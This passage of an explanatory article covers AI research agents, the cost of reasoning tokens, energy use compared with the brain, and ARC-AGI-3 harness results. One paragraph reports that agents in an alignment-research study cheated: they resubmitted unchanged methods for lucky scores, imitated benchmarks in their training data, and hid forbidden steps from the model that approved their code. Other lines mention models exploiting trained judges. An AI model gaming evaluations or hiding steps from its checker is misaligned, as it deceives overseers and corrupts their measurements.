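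The agents dropped ideas too early and then stuck with their projects for too long. Each started with its most ambitious hypothesis, dropped it after a small, weak test, and moved on to a safer one. The agent working on alarms rejected six approaches within 14 hours and never changed direction again, though it had more than 100 hours left. The other planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent.

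Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, to check whether OpenClaw had caused the weak results. This agent improved on the first attempt by finding a real dataset, but it spent the entire $3,000 in just over two days and again produced weak experiments and nothing new.

The study covered only two questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. They had also answered the same questions in their own way. Africa remarked, in an aside that he wouldn't have put in a real review, that the agent had missed the point of his paper. The lead researchers acknowledge that some of them are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The instructions required the agents to write a paper and gave them no way to report that the question was still open, which may have encouraged the unsupported negative claim. Newer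 models might do better. Still, the faults are specific enough for other experts to check, and Kirgis and colleagues have published the reviews for that purpose.

### Ten failures with a score

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, research problems that did have a score. The work is from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, so this is largely a company reporting on its own model. The agents had to train small open models to avoid ten bad behaviours, including deception, flattery and obeying harmful instructions hidden in a document.

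Three to five benchmarks measured each habit. For each benchmark, the program calculated the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score that the new training had closed. It then took the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n results. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of three gaps has an arithmetic mean of 57% but a geometric mean of 40%, and a method that makes no progress on even one benchmark gets zero. This makes it hard to score well by overfitting to a single benchmark.

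Five agents worked on each habit in parallel for up to 48 hours. They shared a leaderboard and could build on one another's code, much as AlphaEvolve's models build on programs in its database. Before each experiment, an agent wrote a short paper describing its method, and another model checked that the code matched the description and used no forbidden data. Each method was then trained for about 30 minutes on one chip. The program rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

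The agents succeeded on all ten habits. For every habit, the top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the methods selected for further tests still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also mostly worked when an automated auditor tried to provoke the bad behaviour in conversation. But when the agents had only one benchmark to optimise, the improvement didn't generalise, so using several different tests contributed a lot to the result.

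Anthropic reports that its agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while human researchers closed 20%. The comparison favors the agents. The 28 researchers each had up to eight hours to propose an idea and never saw how it scored, while the agents could try again after every result. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 noisy scores. If all 150 methods were equally good, the highest score would on average be about 2.6 standard deviations too high by chance. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat this as a direct comparison. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an earlier Anthropic project by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, also claimed that agents outperformed people on a different scored problem.

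The monitors detected cheating in about 38 of 1,601 runs (2.4%), which the team excluded. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. Others built training data to imitate the benchmark, or hid a forbidden step from the model that approved their code. Kirgis and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in their logs and found no significant cases. That could be chance, since they had only a handful of runs, but their agents also had no score to improve.

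The study's first title was *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and adds the important condition "well-characterized", meaning that people had already defined these failures and built ways to measure them.

In September 2026, OpenAI made a similar claim about its agents. It said that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern", a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days.

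### What people still supply

| | AlphaEvolve | Chen and colleagues | Kirgis and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question | People | People | People |
| Measure of success | A score function written by the user | Benchmarks that people chose and tested | No score, only AI reviews |
| Ideas to try | Models, sometimes with hints from people | Agents | Agents |
| Final judgement | An exact check or an expert | An unseen benchmark and automated audits | The original researchers |

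Coming up with ideas seems to be the easiest part of research to hand over to AI. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and 30 without one, and both groups did about equally well. When they accepted only methods that a model rated as novel, the winning methods' novelty scores rose above those of the human ideas for both habits they tried. Africa and Nguyen also thought their agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and close to their own early attempts.

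Judging the results is harder to automate. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that if AI reviewers can recognise weak papers, developers could use the reviewers' verdicts as rewards in training. However, both papers in the experiment deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good. A better test would include strong papers to see whether the reviewer accepts them. Even a reviewer that passed might become unreliable once models were trained on its verdicts, since DeepSeek's models learned to exploit trained judges.

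The UK AI Security Institute warns that in research that is hard to supervise, agents under pressure to satisfy human reviewers will tend to make the mistakes those reviewers are least likely to catch. It also warns that models with similar training may make the same mistakes, so agreement among AI reviewers could be weaker evidence than agreement among people.

A loop could also write its own score function, but something would then have to judge whether that function was good. AlphaEvolve can already improve its own prompts because the user's score function shows which prompts lead to better programs. Nothing similar shows which score function leads to better mathematics. A benchmark can be partly checked by seeing whether gains on it carry over to other tests, as Chen and colleagues did, but people still have to choose those tests.

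*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, found that AI systems that improve themselves tend to gain more when there is a stronger way to check their results. The survey treats choosing what is worth evaluating as a separate, earlier problem. A better verifier doesn't help with that choice, and feedback on it is slow, since it can take years to find out whether a research question was worth asking. Nearly all the systems surveyed work towards a goal that someone else has set. Very few revise their own definition of "better" without a person checking, though AI companies may have unpublished systems that do.

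## Time, energy and money compared with human thinking

Most of the loops in these cases use extra computation to get better answers. Whether that makes them less efficient than a person depends on what is measured, since a system can learn a game in fewer moves than a person and still cost far more to run.

The cost of a solution also has to include failed attempts. If an attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, a solved problem costs c/p on average, provided that someone can tell which attempts succeeded. If each attempt costs $1 and one in ten works, a solution costs $10 on average, plus the cost of checking about ten answers.

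### Tokens and seconds

The obvious measure of human effort is time. For a reasoning model, clock time depends heavily on the hardware, so researchers usually count the tokens in its chain of thought instead. Andrea Gregor de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues (2025) at MIT compared the two. MIT News' *The cost of thinking* describes how they gave people and reasoning models the same seven types of problem, timing the people to the millisecond. Problems that took people longer also led the models to write more. The types of problem lined up too, with arithmetic cheapest for both and ARC puzzles most expensive. (Their preprint, *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, had covered four types.)

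In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, Hu and Wang (2026) report that DeepSeek-R1's effort correlates with human times at 0.57 on average within a type of problem and 0.97 across types, where 1 is a perfect match. Squaring 0.57 gives 0.32, so human times account for about a third of the variation in the model's effort within a typical type. The correlation across types is much higher, but it is based on only seven data points.

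A correlation also doesn't depend on scale. If R1 had written a thousand times as many tokens on every problem, both correlations would be the same. The result therefore shows that the same problems tend to take more effort for people and models, but not how much effort either needs. It also doesn't show that they solve the problems in the same way. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) acknowledges this limit in its own comparison of people and models on content moderation.

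Question length might explain part of the match between human response times and model token counts, since a longer question takes a person longer to read and may give a model more to write about. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) found a correlation of 0.67 between question length and human response times. The link between time and tokens remained after correcting for length, most clearly for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B. However, *Pseudowords as probes* (2026), which used 50 invented words, found some positive correlations for OpenAI's o4-mini but no general correspondence between tokens and human effort.

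Other critics suspect that token counts mostly reflect a trained habit of writing at length. Hu and Wang describe an experiment in which raising GPT-OSS-120B's effort setting hardly changed its accuracy on five of six tasks, and the model wrote lengthy reasoning even for 2 + 2. In their own experiment, token counts matched human times almost equally well at low, medium and high effort. They conclude that training fixes how a model divides its effort among problems. But the setting barely changed how much the model wrote on arithmetic problems, so it could hardly have changed the correlation there.

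Their arithmetic comparisons are better evidence against the habit theory. Sums with more digits, more numbers, a carry or a subtraction led to longer chains than simpler sums in 47 of 48 comparisons. They also cite a study of smaller models trained to imitate a reasoning model's output. Those models still wrote long chains, but the average correlation with human times fell from 0.64 to 0.34, so length alone doesn't produce the match.

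### Who gives up

People and reasoning models can find the same problems hard and still behave differently when they get stuck. Han-yu Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reanalysed the MIT data to compare successful and failed attempts. On ARC puzzles, people who succeeded took about 27% longer than people who failed at the same puzzle. The models' failed reasoning chains were about twice as long as their successful ones overall, and still tended to be longer when Wang compared attempts at the same puzzle.

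Some of the people seem to have given up early. Among failed human attempts, the fastest quarter had a median of 16 changes to the grid and the slowest quarter had 79. The models' failed reasoning chains contained more words like "wait" and "actually" than successful chains of similar length. Results on intuitive reasoning were in the same direction. On a test of relations between objects, however, the models' result depended on how Wang fitted the data, and each model had made only five to eight errors. Each model tried each puzzle only once, so the comparison on any one puzzle is between different models.

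Long failures make a loop more expensive than its average success would suggest. If a successful attempt costs c₁ and a failed one costs c₂, the average cost of a solved problem is

c₁ + c₂ × (1 − p) / p

If one attempt in ten succeeds and every attempt costs $1, a solution costs $10 on average. If each failed attempt costs $2 instead, a solution costs $19. A better rule for when to abandon an attempt could therefore save a lot of money even if no more problems were solved, although a rule that cuts off long attempts will also stop some that were about to succeed.

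### Thinking longer than necessary

Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens on one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, while Deep Think used 138,000 on the same puzzle, over 1,400 times as many. Chollet and colleagues note that higher reasoning modes tend to write longer chains of reasoning even when the task doesn't require them. Researchers call this overthinking when the extra reasoning doesn't improve the answer.

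The last few correct answers on a benchmark can take many more tokens than the average correct answer. *Exstill* (2026) reports DeepSeek's figures for its V4.1-Flash model, which scored 67.1% across eight reasoning benchmarks at an effort setting of 25 and 76.3% at 100, using about 2.5 times as many output tokens. If one question at the lower setting takes one unit of tokens, a correct answer takes about 1.5 units on average. The higher setting uses another 1.5 units per question and gets 9.2 more questions right out of 100, so each additional correct answer takes about 16 units, or 11 times the original average.

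*The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that reasoning typically made up 94.7% of the cost of running a reasoning model, and that raising the reasoning effort often improved accuracy only slightly. In *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, each GPT-5 decision cost nearly 30 times as much at low effort as at minimal effort, and about 100 times as much at medium effort. The extra reasoning helped the strongest models resist irrelevant influences, such as a preselected option.

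Longer reasoning is sometimes clearly worth paying for. In *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026), reasoning increased one Qwen model's output 21-fold but cut some kinds of mechanical error by a factor of three to five. It is hard to tell in advance which problems need it, and models aren't always good at this. The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* covers research on that failure, though the researchers used only 40 initial tasks and no proprietary models.

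Where a verifier exists, it may be cheaper to skip the thinking and try again. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) compared one attempt with full reasoning against several attempts without it, on two sets of formal proof problems where a checker can pick out a correct proof:

| Problem set | Method | Problems solved | Total tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MiniF2F | One attempt, with thinking | 34.8% | 744,000 |
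| MiniF2F | Several attempts, without thinking | 36.4% | 190,000 |
| ProofNet | One attempt, with thinking | 5.5% | 605,000 |
| ProofNet | Several attempts, without thinking | 6.9% | 146,000 |

The short attempts needed about a quarter of the tokens and were six to seven times faster.

### A 20-watt brain

The brain runs on about 20 watts, so ten minutes of thinking takes about 3.3 watt-hours. Google has estimated that the median text prompt to its Gemini apps uses 0.24 watt-hours, so ten minutes of human thought uses about as much energy as 14 such prompts. At that rate, the four calls in the baker's problem would use 0.96 watt-hours, which the brain uses in nearly three minutes, so a schoolchild who solves it in one minute would use less energy.

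But the median prompt is a poor guide to a reasoning model, which may run the network many thousands of times before it answers. Google's figure doesn't come with a token count, so suppose that it covers a 300-token answer, or 0.0008 watt-hours per token. If the cost per token stayed the same, the two attempts at the ARC puzzle would compare like this:

| Model | Reasoning tokens | Estimated energy | Brain time for the same energy |
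| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96 | 0.08 Wh | 14 seconds |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | 138,000 | 110 Wh | 5.5 hours |

These estimates could easily be several times too high or too low, because they ignore the computation needed to read the puzzle and the size of the model. Even so, most people would take longer than 14 seconds to solve an ARC puzzle and much less than five hours. The same company's models can therefore do much better or much worse than the brain on a single puzzle, depending on the mode.

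Large loops compare worse with human thinking on energy. DeepSeek's proof-writing system began with 4,160 calls on each of its hardest problems. Even at the rate for a median prompt, which is surely too low for pages of mathematics, those calls would use about 1,000 watt-hours, as much energy as a human brain uses in 50 hours. A contestant at the International Mathematical Olympiad has an average of an hour and a half per problem.

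All of these numbers depend on what is counted. A brain can't work without a body, and an adult at rest uses around 100 watts in total. Counting the whole body, ten minutes of thinking takes about 17 watt-hours, equal to 69 median prompts instead of 14. But the brain uses nearly as much energy when a person is daydreaming, so if only the extra energy spent on a problem counts, human thought uses very little.

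Learning also uses energy. Running a brain for 18 years takes about 3,200 kilowatt-hours. Spread over the 72,000 working hours of a 40-year career, that adds 44 watts to the brain's 20, roughly tripling the energy used in each working hour. For a model, suppose that training takes 50 gigawatt-hours, a figure chosen only for illustration. Shared among 100 billion prompts, this adds 0.5 watt-hours to each and also triples the energy used, but among a trillion prompts it adds only 0.05. Each person needs a separate upbringing, whereas any number of copies of a model can use the same trained weights, so training a popular model can take an enormous amount of energy and still add very little to each answer.

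### What a solved problem costs

Hiring a person costs far more than the energy their brain uses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* makes this comparison for the interactive puzzle games in its newest benchmark. ARC Prize paid each human tester $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game completed. Testers attempted about nine games per session, so each attempt cost about $12.78 before bonuses. If their brains had run on electricity at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, the energy for each attempt would have cost about 0.067 cents, roughly 19,000 times less than the fee.

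A model's price is closer to its running costs, though a company can sell below cost or add a margin. The cheaper of Astra's two best-known runs on ARC Prize's semi-private games cost $18,817 and scored 99.9%. Of the benchmark's 135 games, 25 are public, so the semi-private set has at most 110, and Astra cost at least $171 per game. Human testers earned $17.78 for each game they finished. Even if half of all human attempts had failed, each completed game would have cost about $31 in fees, less than a fifth of what Astra cost.

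Models do much better on work that takes a single call. *Multimodal LLM vs. Human-Measured Features for AI Predictions of Autism* compared people and models at annotating home videos for features that help to predict autism. A person took 5 to 10 minutes and cost $5 to $10 per video. Gemini 2.5 Pro took about a minute and cost 11.3 cents, and predictions from its annotations were 89.6% accurate. Gemini 2.0 Flash took 15 seconds and cost less than a cent, and predictions from its annotations were 80% accurate. Whether either model saves money overall depends on the cost of a wrong prediction, which could easily exceed the $5 saved on a video.

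A loop can quickly use up this advantage. At 11.3 cents a call, a program can make 44 calls before it costs as much as the cheapest human annotation. Self-Refine with four rounds makes nine calls, which would cost about a dollar. The 104 calls in the method of Bilal and colleagues would cost nearly $12, and DeepSeek's 4,160 opening calls would cost $470. The total depends as much on the number of calls as on the price per call, which varies greatly with the task and the model.

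Costs are harder to compare for research, because few attempts have clearly succeeded. The two Claude agents that wrote conference papers for Kirgis and colleagues each used less than $1,500 in model calls, far less than months of a researcher's time would cost. But the experts rejected both papers, so the cost of producing an acceptable one is still unknown.

Elapsed time can also understate the work done. OpenAI reportedly found its Navier–Stokes proof in 88 hours, but it used about ten thousand agents. If all of them worked throughout, that was about 880,000 agent-hours, or roughly 100 years of continuous work for one agent. Human mathematicians can't be copied to work in parallel like this, so the agents' speed is a real advantage, but it isn't evidence that they use resources economically.

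### Falling prices and growing bills

The price of a given score can drop quickly. Poetiq's loop cost $31 per ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, and about a month later GPT-5.2 achieved almost the same score for $1.90 per puzzle. At the rate ARC Prize paid its testers, about $77 an hour, $31 would pay for 24 minutes of a person's time and $1.90 would pay for 90 seconds. A person who needs five minutes per puzzle would cost about $6.40, roughly a fifth of the loop's cost but more than three times GPT-5.2's.

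This is only one benchmark, and companies had a strong incentive to improve their results on it. Part of the drop in cost may come from training on similar puzzles, which wouldn't make unfamiliar work cheaper. Chollet and colleagues expect costs to keep falling as engineering improves, making more tasks practical to automate, but they think many tasks that current methods could automate are still too expensive to be worth it.

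Lower token prices don't necessarily mean lower spending. If the price per token halves and a user chooses an effort setting that produces 2.5 times as many tokens, the bill rises by a quarter, though the answers may well be better. A comparison with human labour has to use the price of the setting that solves the task, and on hard problems that is often the expensive one.

### Counting moves instead of thoughts

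Chollet's definition of intelligence is about how efficiently a system learns, which none of the units above captures. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, tries to measure this directly. It puts the player in an unfamiliar game with no instructions, and the player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring. If a person needs h actions to complete a level and the model needs a, the model's score for that level is

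min(1, (h/a)²)

A model that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. The ratio of the person's actions to the model's is squared so that brute force earns little, and a model gets no bonus for using fewer actions than the person. Later levels carry more weight because they require a better understanding of the game.

The benchmark counts only actions that change the game, so a model can reason at any length before each move without losing points. The score therefore reflects how much experience of the game the model needs, but not how much computation the model uses.

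Sources differ on which human sets the standard. The Decoder reported at the launch that it was the second-best of ten first-time players. ARC Prize's September analysis of Astra uses the median among players who completed the level. If the second-best player took 20 actions and the median player took 40, a model that took 40 would score 25% against the second-best player and 100% against the median player.

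ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, but a typical person wouldn't necessarily score 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) uses gameplay logs to estimate that the average human tester scored 48%. OpenAI has an interest in a low human baseline, but some gap between the average score and 100% is to be expected when the standard comes from the players who did well.

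Models improved very quickly. At the launch, the best score was 0.37%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. In April, ARC Prize revised its paper and gave the best score as 0.5%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 7.8%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September with the same kind of minimal scaffold. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected people to still need fewer actions than models even after models learned to finish the games.

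### One model, two scores

Astra's other score, 99.9%, comes from a different harness. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own system for managing the context window, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next. When the record gets too long, the system replaces older material with a summary, a process OpenAI calls compaction.

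In OpenAI's earlier work on GPT-5.6 Sol, the official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again before each move. It could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old material raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output tokens by a factor of six.

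These are ARC Prize's results for Astra on the semi-private games:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
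| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

The effort setting made little difference when Astra had good memory. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored higher with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. On the games and settings Astra solved in both harnesses, the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens and was about 3.7 times faster.

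Maximum effort was also the cheapest setting in both harnesses, the opposite of what overthinking would produce. A model that understands the game sooner probably needs fewer moves, and each avoided move saves a call. Spending more on each step can therefore reduce the cost of the whole task, so the cheapest setting for a single question may be the wrong choice for a long task.

Which score to use depends on the comparison. The Standard harness tests every company's model under the same conditions, so 62.7% is the figure to compare with Opus 5's 30.2%. TNW admits that its own launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. The Provider Adapter is arguably fairer for comparison with a human player, because people don't lose their train of thought after every move, and it is also closer to how people use the model. According to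 The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet would let providers use their own general-purpose settings only if they report the settings and the cost clearly. In late October 2026, EconoTimes was still reporting the same two scores for Astra.

A general memory system differs from a scaffold written for particular games. The Decoder reports that in a test with Duke University, the older Claude Opus 4.6 used a hand-made harness and scored 97.1% on a game the harness's designers knew, but 0% on one they didn't. Astra can write such tools for itself. In another setup that let it run code, it built a navigation program for a maze game, then added programs for fighting guards and predicting patrols, and checked their predictions against what happened. The human testers had no code interpreter or scratchpad, so ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and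 its tools together.

In the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. So it learned these games from about half as much play as a typical successful tester, at at least ten times the price. But the action count excludes everything the player learned before the first move, which for a language model includes far more text than a person could ever read.
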